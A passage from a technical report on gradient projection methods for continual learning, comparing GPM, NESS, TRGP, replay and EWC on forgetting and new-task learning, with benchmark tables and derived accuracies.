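Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the old task's gradients, θ is the smallest angle between the spans of the old and new gradients, and Δw is the weight change the new task requires. Forgetting is therefore a risk when the tasks are closely aligned, unless the network already solves the new task, so that Δw is zero.

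For several later tasks, their bound adds one such term per task. The sum can be too low, because two changes of 1 in the same direction give a squared change of 4, while their separate squares add up to 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks corrects this.

Doan and colleagues then propose PCA-OGD, which stores the main directions of a larger sample of gradients instead of individual gradients. If it stores d directions per task, the bound depends on σ_{d+1}, the largest omitted singular value, instead of σ₁. This applies the principle behind GPM's energy threshold to gradients over the whole network. On rotated digits, 100 main directions worked about as well as 200 individual gradients. With equal memory, forgetting was 11.7 points for PCA-OGD and 16.5 for OGD. On shuffled pixels, where the tasks share less structure, the figures were 9.1 and 9.7.

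For training without projection, the same theory can predict forgetting before training on the new task begins. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, calculate the change in every old output from the unprojected kernel and the network's current errors on the new task. With squared error, the prediction is exact when only a linear output head trains. With a frozen ResNet-18, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means the same direction. When the whole network trains, the prediction is only approximate.

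Hidekel and Raviv also tested GPM on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, using a frozen network and one shared head. GPM reached only about 10% final accuracy at every threshold they tried, compared with 39.9% for their own method, which penalises changes in the old outputs most prone to drift. They argue that GPM protects the wrong directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because only the head trains here, so exact projection would preserve every score on the old inputs.

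One possible cause is that a single direction held about 65% of the features' energy. GPM may therefore have met its threshold by covering mostly what the images had in common, while missing the smaller differences between classes. Alternatively, the head may have kept the first task but been unable to learn the others, which would also give an average of about 10%. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish loss of stability from loss of plasticity.

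### What the theorems say about new tasks

The layerwise theorem, the residual bounds, the no-forgetting theorem and the overlap bounds concern only stability, so they would all hold even for a network that stopped learning after the first task. Lin et al. and Taheri et al. derive results for old and new tasks together, but for plain training without projection.

Bennani and colleagues' formula for f_new implies that if λ is zero and K̃ has an inverse, the network fits every new training example exactly while keeping its output on every stored one. Putting the new examples X into the formula gives f_old(X) + ỹ, which equals their targets. K̃ has an inverse when the new examples' gradients are still linearly independent after projection. This is the wide-network counterpart of the condition for one set of weights to fit both tasks.

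If a new example's gradient lies entirely in the span of the stored gradients, training can't change the network's output on that example, just as it can't change the output on a protected old example. If a small part of the gradient remains after projection, the network can still fit the example, but the weights have to move much further. In the case with two examples, removing 99% of the second gradient's squared length raises the squared length of the required weight change from 2 to 101. An exact fit to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good test accuracy on the new task.

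Belieni and colleagues point out that layer-by-layer projection can also block learning before a layer's memory is full, because the new task's inputs to that layer may already lie in the stored subspace.

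## How much old and new accuracy does strict projection keep in experiments?

On standard image benchmarks, a network trained with strict projection loses very little accuracy on old tasks, as long as it is given the identity of the task at test time. It can be less accurate on new tasks, however. On two of the four main benchmarks that Saha and colleagues used for GPM, accuracy just after training on a task is about five percentage points lower with projection than with replay. On the other two, the methods are nearly equal. When the network has to choose among the classes of all tasks so far, the best replay methods are much more accurate than projection.

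### The original GPM experiments

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on four sequences of image tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Network | Output heads | Passes over each task's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted digits | 10, each with the pixels of MNIST digits shuffled differently | Two hidden layers of 100 units | One, shared | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10, with ten classes each | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers | One per task | Up to 200 |
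| miniImageNet (larger photographs) | 20, with five classes each | Reduced ResNet-18 | One per task | 10 |
| 5-Datasets | 5, each a different image collection | Reduced ResNet-18 | One per task | Up to 100 |

The collections in 5-Datasets are small photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, printed letters and pictures of clothing.

The competing methods included EWC, OWM, OGD, GEM and A-GEM, which were introduced earlier. The replay method stored a random sample of old images and mixed them into training. Its buffer held 1,000 images for the digits, 2,000 for CIFAR-100, 500 for miniImageNet and 3,000 for 5-Datasets. Hard attention to the task (HAT) learns which units each task needs and protects their weights from later training, so it needs the task's identity at test time. Joint training, which trains on all tasks at once, served as an upper bound.

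The table shows final average accuracy in per cent, with backward transfer in percentage points in brackets. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | 5-Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.91 (−3) | 72.48 (0) | 60.41 (0) | 91.22 (−1) |
| Replay | 87.24 (−11) | 71.73 (−6) | 58.94 (−7) | 88.31 (−4) |
| A-GEM | 83.56 (−14) | 63.98 (−15) | 57.24 (−12) | 84.04 (−12) |
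| EWC | 89.97 (−4) | 68.80 (−2) | 52.01 (−12) | 88.64 (−4) |
| HAT | – | 72.06 (0) | 59.78 (−3) | 91.32 (−1) |
| OWM | 90.71 (−1) | 50.94 (−30) | – | – |
| Joint training | 96.70 | 79.58 | 69.46 | 91.54 |

GPM had the highest final accuracy of the sequential methods on three benchmarks and came within 0.1 points of HAT on the fourth. Its accuracy on old tasks barely fell as it learned new ones. Its lead over replay was only 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on miniImageNet, and results varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points between runs.

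The lead was much larger on the permuted digits, but it depended on how long the networks trained. After a single pass over each task's data, GPM reached 91.7% and replay 90.6%. With five passes, GPM rose to 93.9% while replay fell to 87.2%. The extra passes raised just-learned accuracy by about two points for both methods, but replay lost more than that to forgetting. Its BWT went from −5 to −11, while GPM's stayed at −3. More training on each task also worsened the final result of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's unprotected network on rotated digits.

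### Accuracy just after learning

Saha and colleagues do not report just-learned accuracy, but it can be calculated from ACC and BWT with the formula given earlier. The percentages below were calculated for this report from their results.

| Method | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | 5-Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 96.6 | 72.5 | 60.4 | 92.0 |
| Replay | 97.1 | 77.1 | 65.6 | 91.5 |
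| A-GEM | 96.2 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 93.6 |
| EWC | 93.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 91.8 |
| HAT | – | 72.1 | 62.6 | 92.1 |
| OWM | 91.6 | 77.9 | – | – |

The paper rounds BWT to the nearest point, so each figure could be off by up to half a point, and a difference between two methods by up to a whole point.

On CIFAR-100, GPM and replay finish with nearly the same accuracy. Replay learns each task to about 77% and then loses some of that accuracy, while GPM learns each task to about 72.5% and keeps it. GPM trains on the first task without restriction, so its shortfall in learning must come from the other nine tasks. If both methods do equally well on the first task, the shortfall averages about 5.2 points over those nine.

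Replay's extra training on old images probably doesn't explain the gap, because A-GEM uses its stored images only to correct the gradient and still reached 77.5%. GPM used a smaller step size than those two methods (0.01 instead of 0.05), but this also seems unlikely to explain the gap, because OWM used the same step size as GPM and reached 77.9%. Replay, A-GEM and OWM are quite different methods, yet they ended up within a point of one another, which suggests that this network can learn the tasks to about 77 or 78% when little restricts its learning. Saha and colleagues did not include an unprotected network, which would have settled the question.

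OWM is also a projection method, but on CIFAR-100 it learned new tasks well and lost 30 points of accuracy on old ones. On the digits it lost only one point but learned less than any other method in the table. Saha and colleagues take the CIFAR-100 result as a sign that OWM scales poorly to convolutional networks. Whatever the cause, a method's results depend heavily on which directions it protects.

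On miniImageNet, GPM learned about five points less than replay and eight less than A-GEM. On the permuted digits, it learned about half a point less than replay, which is within the rounding error, and forgot eight points less. On 5-Datasets, it learned about as well as replay and 1.6 points less than A-GEM. The smaller gaps on these last two benchmarks may partly reflect easier tasks, since a restricted network can still come close to the best achievable accuracy when nearly every method exceeds 90%.

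GPM learned new tasks two to three points better than EWC on the digits and CIFAR-100, and it also forgot less. On 5-Datasets the two learned equally well, within rounding, and GPM again forgot less. These results fit the earlier argument that penalties on individual weights block harmless changes. EWC learned new tasks better than GPM only on miniImageNet, where EWC's accuracy on old tasks fell by 12 points.

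Whether projection improves the trade-off depends on the dataset and the method it is compared with. GPM clearly improves on EWC in most of these experiments, and on replay for the permuted digits. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, GPM forgets less than replay but also learns new tasks less well, by about the same amount.

### What full plasticity would look like

GPM's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 7.1 points below that of joint training, but only part of this gap is lost plasticity. A jointly trained network learns its features from all 100 classes, while a sequential network learning its third task has seen only 30, so it could be less accurate even if nothing restricted its updates. The three methods that learned most freely reached 77 to 78%, compared with 79.6% for joint training, so roughly two of the seven points probably have causes other than projection.

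Joint training can also underestimate the accuracy a network can reach on new tasks. On 5-Datasets it reached 91.5%, below the just-learned accuracy of GPM (92.0%) and A-GEM (93.6%). The joint network had to fit five unrelated datasets at once, while a sequential network can learn them one at a time and only later has to retain what it learned.

A separate network for each task is a better reference because it trains on the same data as the sequential network but doesn't have to preserve accuracy on old tasks. Saha and colleagues made this comparison in another experiment, which divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five related classes. Separate networks averaged 61.00%. GPM reached 57.72% with a BWT of −1, which gives a just-learned accuracy of about 58.7%. About 2.3 points of the 3.3-point difference therefore come from learning the tasks less well, and about one point comes from forgetting.

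This comparison probably understates how much projection reduces plasticity. Each separate network starts from scratch, whereas GPM's network can reuse features from earlier tasks. An unrestricted network trained on the tasks in sequence could reuse them too, and might have done better than 61%. The 61.00% also comes from an earlier paper by another group, so the results are not entirely comparable.

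Results for four methods that add units or weights for new tasks also come from that paper. These methods scored between 50.8% and 56.8% with networks 1.3 to 2.7 times the original size. GPM scored higher without enlarging the network, although that size comparison doesn't count the directions GPM has to store.

The most direct test is to run the same method with and without projection, as *PACE* (2026) does for a pretrained audio model on VocalSet, a collection of singing recordings. Without projection, the model's best accuracy averaged 92.1%, and it later forgot 57.9 points. With projection, its best accuracy averaged 88.2%, and it forgot 23.7 points. *PACE* describes plasticity as maintained, but projection reduced new learning by about four points. Most users would accept that loss for 34 points less forgetting.

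### Raising the threshold

When Saha and colleagues raised the energy threshold on CIFAR-100, forgetting fell and final accuracy rose. They warn that a threshold close to 1 could make new tasks harder to learn.

In the experiment, the reduction in forgetting outweighed any loss of new learning within the range tested, but new learning may still have suffered. For example, suppose that over ten tasks a higher threshold improves BWT from −8 to −1 and ACC from 68% to 72%. Just-learned accuracy would still fall from 75.2% to 72.9%.

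The result also depends on how much free space the network has. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GPM had stored 1,012 of 2,048 possible directions in the last protected layer, so about half were still free. For the much smaller network used on the permuted digits, Saha and colleagues lowered the first layer's threshold to 0.95 to help the network learn new tasks. For 5-Datasets they used 0.965 throughout. Their use of different thresholds for different benchmarks suggests that more protection is not always better.

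The more recent *Learning in the Null Space* tests a method called NESS, which trains only within directions that old inputs barely use. Raising its threshold frees more directions, whereas raising GPM's frees fewer. With a high threshold, the network approached ordinary unprotected training and forgot a great deal, while with a very low one it could struggle to learn new tasks. Intermediate values, 0.0005 and 0.001, gave the best results.

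### Training only in the free directions

NESS keeps its free directions fixed and trains only the coefficients that combine them, so it works with any optimiser. Training begins from the old network because the coefficients start at zero. After training, NESS adds the learned change to the weights. Each task has its own output head.

NESS is stricter than GPM at the settings used for CIFAR-100. With a threshold of 0.001, each free direction can account for at most a millionth of the old inputs' total squared length. Even if all 2,048 directions in a layer were free, they would account for at most 0.2% of it, so NESS protects at least 99.8%. GPM's energy threshold rises from 97% to 99.7%.

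*Learning in the Null Space* compares NESS with new runs of GPM, using five random seeds. It reports BWT to two decimal places, which avoids the rounding problem. The table shows NESS trained with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent. As before, just-learned accuracy is calculated here.

| Benchmark | Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | GPM | 71.63 | −0.28 | 71.9 |
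| CIFAR-100 | NESS | 72.46 | 0.03 | 72.4 |
| 5-Datasets | GPM | 90.61 | −1.17 | 91.5 |
| 5-Datasets | NESS | 90.20 | −0.58 | 90.7 |
| miniImageNet | GPM | 63.56 | −1.39 | 64.9 |
| miniImageNet | NESS | 63.72 | 0.41 | 63.3 |

In the new runs on CIFAR-100, GPM reached 71.9% accuracy on tasks it had just learned, close to the 72.5% derived from the original paper. NESS reached about the same accuracy despite its stricter protection. Two methods that relax the constraint reached 75 to 77% in the same comparison, so the network could have learned the new tasks better.

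On the other two benchmarks, NESS forgot less than GPM but also learned slightly less, and the two ended with similar final accuracy. NESS seems to strike a different balance between learning and forgetting, although the miniImageNet difference is well within the noise, since GPM's final accuracy there ranged from 61.1% to 66.6% across seeds. *Learning in the Null Space* compares methods mainly by BWT, which favours giving up some new learning to reduce forgetting.

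The miniImageNet results also cast doubt on the size of the gap in the original experiment. GPM's just-learned accuracy was 60.4% in 2021, with ten passes over each task's data, and 64.9% in the new runs, which allowed up to 100. Projection shortens each step, so ten passes may have been too few, and part of the original five-point shortfall could reflect slow learning rather than a lasting limit. Replay might also have improved with longer training, but the comparison has no new replay runs. It takes its figures for A-GEM, EWC and HAT from earlier work, so they aren't a fair comparison for GPM's new score.

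NESS also needs more access to old data than GPM does. Before each new task, it uses layer inputs from earlier tasks to find the free directions, though it doesn't train on those inputs. The paper acknowledges that this access may be unrealistic in many applications.

### How far the results reproduce

*LibContinual* reimplements 19 continual learning methods in one framework. Its version of GPM reached a final accuracy of 74.4% on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 72.5% in the original paper and 71.6% in the NESS comparison. Because GPM's results varied by 2.8 points between these implementations, its original leads of 0.4 points over HAT and 0.8 over replay are too small to establish a ranking. The gap of nearly five points in just-learned accuracy is harder to attribute to implementation, particularly as GPM's figure was slightly lower in the NESS runs than in the original paper.

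The comparison with replay also depends on how memory is counted. Saha and colleagues gave replay a buffer about the same size as GPM's largest possible memory, counting each pixel value as one stored number. But an entry in a stored direction usually takes four bytes, while a pixel value fits in one. On CIFAR-100, GPM actually stored about 3.3 million numbers after ten tasks, or 13.4 megabytes, which is enough for roughly 4,400 images, more than twice as many as replay had.

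*LibContinual* counts 50.2 megabytes of memory for GPM on CIFAR-100 and 9.9 for iCaRL, a well-known replay method with 2,000 stored images. Much of the difference comes from the networks, which these totals include, because GPM's network has 14 times as many weights. Excluding the network in use, GPM needs 23.4 megabytes and iCaRL 8.0. GPM's figure also assumes that every layer's memory is full, which was far from true after ten tasks.

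Replay can make use of extra memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% to over 90% as its budget grew from 4 to 100 megabytes. But 100 megabytes can hold around 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the method is then close to retraining on all the data. GPM can't use extra memory this way, since its memory can't exceed the number of input directions in the network.

### Where replay wins

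In class-incremental learning, where inputs come without task labels, replay has a clear advantage because it can train the network on old and new classes together.

Saha and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, adding one digit at a time. GPM reached 70.7% with a BWT of −26. Two methods that train on generated examples of old digits reached 81.8% and 59.6%. EWC scored 10%, no better than guessing. Saha and colleagues concluded that good performance in this setting probably requires some form of replay, and suggested adding a small amount of replay to GPM.

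GPM's 26-point loss must come from parts of the test inputs that the stored directions missed, because exact projection would have kept every score on an old input the same, including the scores for digits not yet learned. When a task contains only one digit, the network can reduce its training loss by raising that digit's score for every image, so even a small unprotected part of an old input may be enough to change the prediction. Just-learned accuracy doesn't measure plasticity here, because a network that always predicted the newest digit would score 100%.

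*LibContinual* compares more methods, mainly in class-incremental learning. In one experiment, the network learned the five collections in 5-Datasets one after another, then had to choose among all their classes. In another, the classes were shuffled, so one task could mix digits with photographs of animals. In a third, the network trained on each image only once. ER-ACE is a replay method that limits the sudden disruption of old features when new classes arrive. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

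| Method | 5-Datasets, one collection at a time | 5-Datasets, classes shuffled | CIFAR-100, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 69.9 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| ER-ACE (replay) | 85.9 | 82.7 | 24.7 |
| iCaRL (replay) | 81.2 | 81.8 | 16.2 |
| LUCIR (replay) | 66.7 | 49.5 | 6.5 |
| EWC | 26.2 | 28.7 | 5.3 |

GPM beats EWC by a wide margin in all three columns, but the better replay methods score 11 to 20 points higher than GPM on 5-Datasets. LUCIR's scores show that storing images does not guarantee a good result. LUCIR was designed for repeated passes over the data, and several replay methods of that kind did worse than GPM in the single-pass test.

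GPM's result on the five collections probably comes mainly from the difficulty of choosing between classes from different collections, which the network was never trained on together. *LibContinual* suggests that the cause may be too little plasticity. But in Saha and colleagues' experiment, which also differed in other ways, the network was told which collection each image came from, and GPM learned the same five collections to about 92% and kept 91%. Projection can preserve the old scores, but it gives the network no old examples for learning to compare old classes with new ones.

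In the single-pass test, GPM also fell behind iCaRL as the sequence continued. Averaged over measurements after each task, GPM's accuracy was 22.5% and iCaRL's was 19.7%, but after the last task iCaRL's was higher by nearly three percentage points. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, GPM finished at 2.4% and ER-ACE at 20.6%.

Replay requires keeping old data, which privacy rules or storage limits may prevent. Liu and Chang (2026) therefore warn, in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, that direct comparisons between methods with and without stored examples can mislead. Comparisons among methods that store no examples also need care. Liu and Chang point out that EWC protects important weights too little because it measures importance from the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes once the network is confident in its answers. They correct this by reversing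 the signs of the class scores when calculating importance.

In class-incremental tests without stored examples, the corrected version clearly outperformed standard EWC. GPM's advantage over EWC in the older experiments may therefore come partly from a flaw in how EWC measures weight importance and partly from the difference between penalising weights and projecting updates.

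## When does projection leave too little room for a new task?

Projection can leave too little room for a new task when the task's inputs lie close to the old-input subspace, which can slow learning from the second task onwards. It can also happen when earlier tasks have filled most of a layer's directions, a shortage that develops as the sequence grows.

### How overlap weakens each step

Let θ be the angle between a new input x′ and the old-input subspace. The part of x′ outside the subspace, x′⊥, then has length ‖x′‖ sin θ. If the error on x′ is δ′, a plain step of size η changes the output on x′ by −ηδ′‖x′‖². A projected step changes it by

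−ηδ′‖x′⊥‖² = −ηδ′‖x′‖² × sin²θ

and so keeps a share sin²θ of the effect. To remove the error completely, the weights must move by at least |δ′| / (‖x′‖ sin θ), which is 1/sin θ times as far as without projection.

The longer weight change lies entirely along x′⊥, so it also makes the new output more sensitive to noise in that direction. Noise that shifts the input along x′⊥ by 5% of the input's length shifts the output by 5% / sin θ of the correction the layer has just learned. The table uses a step size at which plain gradient descent would remove the error in one step.

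| Angle θ | Share of the step's effect kept | Weight change needed, relative to plain training | Steps to cut the error below a tenth | Output shift from 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 53° | 64% | 1.25 | 3 | 6% |
| 30° | 25% | 2 | 9 | 10% |
| 16° | 8% | 3.6 | 29 | 18% |
| 5° | 0.8% | 11.5 | 302 | 57% |
| 0° | 0% | No change is enough | Never | – |

The rows for 53° and 16° use the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, 0.28) from the earlier examples. A larger step size can sometimes make up for the slow learning, but it doesn't shorten the weight change or reduce the sensitivity to noise.

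Overlap between new and old inputs can also cause forgetting, because learning the new task can then take larger weight changes, which can do more damage to the network's outputs on old inputs that the stored directions only partly cover. A new task whose inputs lie at 5° to the old ones may therefore disturb those outputs much more than one at 90°, even though projection removes nearly all of the 5° task's gradient.

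### Flipped inputs and orthogonal inputs

The two toy cases in Lin and colleagues' *TRGP*, described earlier, correspond to the two ends of this table. In one, the new task flips the signs of the old inputs but keeps the same labels and output head. The angle is 0°, so projection keeps the layer's weights at W even though the new task needs −W. In the other, the new inputs are orthogonal to the old ones, so the angle is 90° and projection leaves the gradient unchanged.

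A deep network can avoid the first case. If the new task has its own output head, that head can reverse the signs while the protected layers stay unchanged. Units that replace negative values with zero can also send x and −x to the next layer in different directions, as in the earlier example. Even if every protected layer stops changing, a multi-head network can still train a new classifier on its existing features, which may be good enough for a task similar to the old ones.

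### Why similar tasks get the least room

Projection tends to remove more of a new task's gradients when the task is similar to an old one, because similar tasks tend to have similar layer inputs. Yet similar tasks ought to help each other, since features useful for one are often useful for the other. Lin and colleagues reason that when tasks are similar, the weights most important to the new task are also important to the old one, so projection freezes them just when the new task needs to adjust them. They propose letting the new task rescale the frozen weights' contribution. Hess and colleagues likewise note in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that projection methods struggle or break down when the tasks' input spaces overlap substantially.

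How much this matters depends on the answers the new task requires. Shan and colleagues separately measure how much two tasks' input features overlap and how similar their rules are. Projection depends only on the inputs, so it blocks learning of a new task equally whether the new rule agrees or conflicts with the old one.

For example, suppose a unit has weights (1, 0), which are correct for the old input (1, 0), and receives the new input (0.96, 0.28). Its output is already 0.96. If the target is 1, a projected weight change of length 0.14 removes the error. If the target is 0.5, the change must have length 1.64, which is longer than the original weight vector. Projection therefore hinders learning most when a new task has similar inputs to the old ones but different targets. When the targets are also similar, the network has less to learn, though it still can't use the new data to refine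 the features the tasks share.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Gradient Projection Continual Learning*, tested whether the part of the gradient that strict projection removes was useful. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, they let GPM keep 1% or 10% of that part. Accuracy on new tasks just after training rose, which suggests that learning them required weight changes along some of the protected directions.

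Zhao and colleagues also found that updates in directions shared by several old tasks interfered more, per direction, than updates in directions specific to one task. Part of this difference arises because their measure adds up the interference over all old tasks, so it counts a shared direction several times. Still, a single change in a shared direction can affect many tasks, and a new task similar to the old ones is likely to have much of its gradient in these directions.

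### How a layer fills up

Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and each task adds 40 protected directions. After twelve tasks, 480 directions are protected and 32 are free. The thirteenth task's inputs take up those 32, and from the fourteenth task on the layer can't change at all.

Learning becomes harder well before then. If new inputs point in random directions, the share of a step's effect that remains after projection is, on average, the share of directions still free. In this layer, that share is 53% after six tasks and 6% after twelve. After twelve tasks, even inputs from an unrelated task lie mostly in directions the old tasks use, so a typical new input needs a weight change about four times as long as it would without projection.

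*Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) gives each task its own r-dimensional subspace of the network's m final features, and assumes the network is large enough for all the tasks. At most m/r subspaces fit without overlapping, so 512 features with 40 dimensions per task would allow twelve tasks.

Tasks don't all add the same number of directions. The network that Saha and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 has a convolutional layer with 512 inputs. The first task added 197 directions to that layer's memory, the second added 74, and each of the remaining eight added between 14 and 34. Later tasks reused many old directions, but only 39 of the layer's 512 directions were still free after the tenth task. At that point, the network's five protected layers were between 46% and 92% full.

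Dissimilar tasks use up a network's free space faster. GPM had constrained 78% of the available space after five tasks from five different image collections. Twenty tasks from a single collection, miniImageNet, constrained about as much (76%) in nearly the same network, even with a higher energy threshold. Saha and colleagues warn that no new learning is possible once the memory is full, and that the network's size would limit GPM's ability to learn hundreds of such dissimilar tasks.

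Projection removes most of a new task's gradient when the task is similar to earlier ones, though such a task adds few new directions to the protected subspace. A dissimilar task keeps more of its gradient but adds more directions, which leaves less room for later tasks.

The 78% is an average over the whole network, so any particular layer may or may not be full. A network can also keep learning when one layer is full. The second layer of the permuted-digit network was full after six tasks, but the network learned its ten tasks to about 97% on average, presumably because the first layer could still change.

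### What happens in longer sequences

In *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2022) ran GPM on 20 and 50 tasks of permuted digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 units and one shared head. They also tried to leave more room for later tasks by keeping only the most active units in each layer and, during training, more often switching off units that earlier tasks had used heavily. In the table, just-learned accuracy is calculated from the other two columns, assuming the usual definition of BWT.

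| Tasks | Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GPM | 81.2 | −14.7 | 95.2 |
| 20 | GPM with both changes | 89.7 | −1.6 | 91.3 |
| 50 | GPM | 36.6 | −54.3 | 89.8 |
| 50 | GPM with active units only | 55.0 | −31.0 | 85.4 |
| 50 | GPM with both changes | 61.1 | −21.6 | 82.2 |

Over the 50-task sequence, GPM still learned new tasks to about 90% on average, but it forgot more than half of what it had learned. We might instead expect a network that has run out of room to retain its old tasks and fail at new ones.

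Abbasi and colleagues point out that GPM avoids running out of free directions by ignoring those in which old inputs vary little, and that this can cause forgetting. GPM's memory updates could worsen this over time. With a threshold of 0.95, GPM adds no directions for a task once the stored ones capture 95% of that task's energy. All later tasks may then train in the same few remaining directions, with little to prevent each from overwriting what the previous ones learned.

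The two changes reduced forgetting and improved final accuracy, but the network learned new tasks less well than with ordinary GPM. In a different experiment, which divided points on two interlocking spirals into 50 tasks, keeping only the most active units improved both retention and new learning. The inputs had only two dimensions, so exact projection would soon have frozen the first layer, and only the deeper layers could have kept learning.

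Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parameter-efficient Continual Learning for Enhancing Plasticity without Forgetting under Limited Model Capacity* that existing continual learning methods generally do not perform well on long task sequences when model size is limited, so the difficulty is not specific to projection.

### Do wider or pretrained networks have more room?

If each task adds 40 directions regardless of width, doubling a layer's inputs from 512 to 1,024 makes room for 25 tasks instead of 12. Wider networks may also have less interference between tasks even without projection. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) found that the gradients of the first task and those of later tasks became closer to orthogonal as width increased.

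However, *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) argues mathematically that extra width reduces forgetting by less and less as networks grow. These two papers concern continual learning in general. Projection also has a limit at the first layer, because extra hidden units don't add dimensions to the raw data. In a permuted-digit network, that layer has 784 inputs however wide the hidden layers are.

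In Saha and colleagues' experiment, the number of directions added to that layer's memory fell by about a tenth with each task. If this had continued, the memory would have held about 725 of the 784 directions after 20 tasks. Adding units also doesn't reduce overlap if they duplicate old ones, because the angles between inputs stay the same.

A pretrained network already has useful features, so it may need to change less for each task. But the room for change can still vary greatly between layers. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, reports that the energy of layer inputs is distributed very differently across layers. Its method therefore chooses the free directions separately for each layer, instead of protecting the same number in every layer.

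In *Janus-LoRA*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on longer task sequences. They divided ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic images in 200 classes, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They adapted a transformer pretrained on a large image collection using LoRA, which trains a small low-rank matrix added to each frozen weight matrix.

With GPM, accuracy on just-learned tasks was 1.7 points lower than with plain fine-tuning for 5 tasks, 2.5 points lower for 10 and 3.9 points lower for 20. This fits the idea that room for new tasks shrinks as tasks accumulate, but the comparison is imperfect. The model had to choose among all the classes seen so far, so plain fine-tuning could score well on a new task partly by favouring the newest ones.

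### Free directions that a new task can't use

These concerns matter less if real layer inputs occupy relatively few directions, leaving plenty for later tasks. Trivedi and Melwani found about 8 recoverable dimensions in a 512-dimensional layer, which they argue supports methods such as GPM. At 8 directions per task, the layer would have room for 64 tasks. But GPM usually protects many more directions than that, because it protects those that the inputs occupy, and the 8 are only those that a classifier needs to separate ten classes.

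The NESS results in *Learning in the Null Space* are better evidence. NESS trains only in directions that old inputs barely use. It still learned new CIFAR-100 tasks about as well as GPM, but less well than methods with looser constraints.

The number of free directions can also be a poor guide to how much room a new task has. Suppose only 40 of a layer's 512 directions are protected, but 90% of a new task's energy lies within them. The other 472 are free, yet the average projected step keeps only 10% of its effect. Low-dimensional inputs help only if different tasks use different directions. In the frozen network that Hidekel and Raviv tested, about 65% of the features' energy lay in a single direction, so protecting it alone would remove much of a typical gradient.

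Old inputs usually have some component in the free directions, so updates within those directions are usually only approximately orthogonal to the old inputs. *PLATE* (2026) derives a lower bound on worst-case forgetting for such updates. It looks for room for new tasks in the redundancy of pretrained weights, without needing old data.

*Janus-LoRA* describes a related problem, in which features of new classes fall in the space that old classes already occupy. Chen and colleagues compared the features of test images from new classes with the average features of each class, and found that many were closer to an old class than to their own. They argue that strict orthogonality then makes learning much harder, because it penalises placing new concepts in the occupied space. They add a loss term that pushes new features away from an old class once the two become too similar.

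In their ten-task experiment, just-learned accuracy was 83.9% with plain fine-tuning and 78.4% with accurate projection, even though the projection protected only 50 directions in layers with 768 inputs. This supports the view that a new task can lack room while most directions are free, although a bias toward the newest classes may again have inflated the score for plain fine-tuning. Adding the separation term to the projected version raised just-learned accuracy to 81.2% and final accuracy from 74.4% to 75.8%, but BWT worsened from −4.4 to −6.1 points.

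The experiment gives less support to the claim that strict projection makes new classes harder to learn because of crowding. The separation term improved accuracy on just-learned classes by 2.8 points with projection and by 2.3 points without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Crowding seems to make new classes harder to learn whether or not the method projects its updates.

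## Can the constraint be loosened without bringing forgetting back?

The constraint can largely be loosened without bringing forgetting back, at least on short task sequences where the network is given each task's identity. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, several relaxed versions of gradient projection recover roughly half or more of the new learning lost under strict projection, with at most one or two percentage points more forgetting. The largest gains come with some extra forgetting or with extra parameters for every task.

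Comparison with an unprotected network, which the original GPM experiments lacked, makes the size of the gain easier to judge. Chen and Song (2022), in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*, trained one on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks. It finished with an ACC of 58.3% and a BWT of −23.0, so its mean accuracy on each task just after learning it was about 79.0%. The corresponding figure for GPM in the same comparison was 72.1%. Strict projection therefore lowers accuracy on newly learned tasks by about seven points on this benchmark, slightly more than the estimate from the gap to replay.

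### Reusing frozen weights

Trust region gradient projection (TRGP), the method of Lin and colleagues, keeps strict projection for the shared weights, but lets a new task reuse the weights that projection has frozen. Before training on the task, it computes the gradient on one batch and projects it onto each old task's subspace, layer by layer. An old task counts as related if the projection has at least half the gradient's length. Each layer selects up to two of the most closely related tasks and then uses the weights

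W_eff = W + Σⱼ WBⱼ(Qⱼ − I)Bⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the selected tasks. The columns of Bⱼ are the stored directions of old task j, and Qⱼ is a small square matrix that the network learns for the new task. If every Qⱼ is the identity matrix I, W_eff equals W and the method reduces to GPM.

For the unit with weights (1, 0) and old input (1, 0), Q is a single number q, and the effective weights are (q, 0). If the new task flips the sign of the input but keeps the label, q = −1 solves it exactly, whereas strict projection can't learn it. For the new input (0.96, 0.28) with target 0.5, strict projection needed a weight change of length 1.64, but TRGP can set q to about 0.52 and leave W unchanged. The old task still uses q = 1, so its output stays at 1.

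Later training can't change these scaled weights, because it changes W only in directions orthogonal to every Bⱼ. But TRGP gives each task its own version of the layer instead of finding one set of weights for conflicting tasks, so it requires storing the matrices and knowing which task is current. Q can also only transform components that the old weights already have. If a unit has weights (0, 1), its component along (1, 0) is zero and stays zero for any value of q.

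The table shows the results of Lin and colleagues, with just-learned accuracy calculated from the other two measures.

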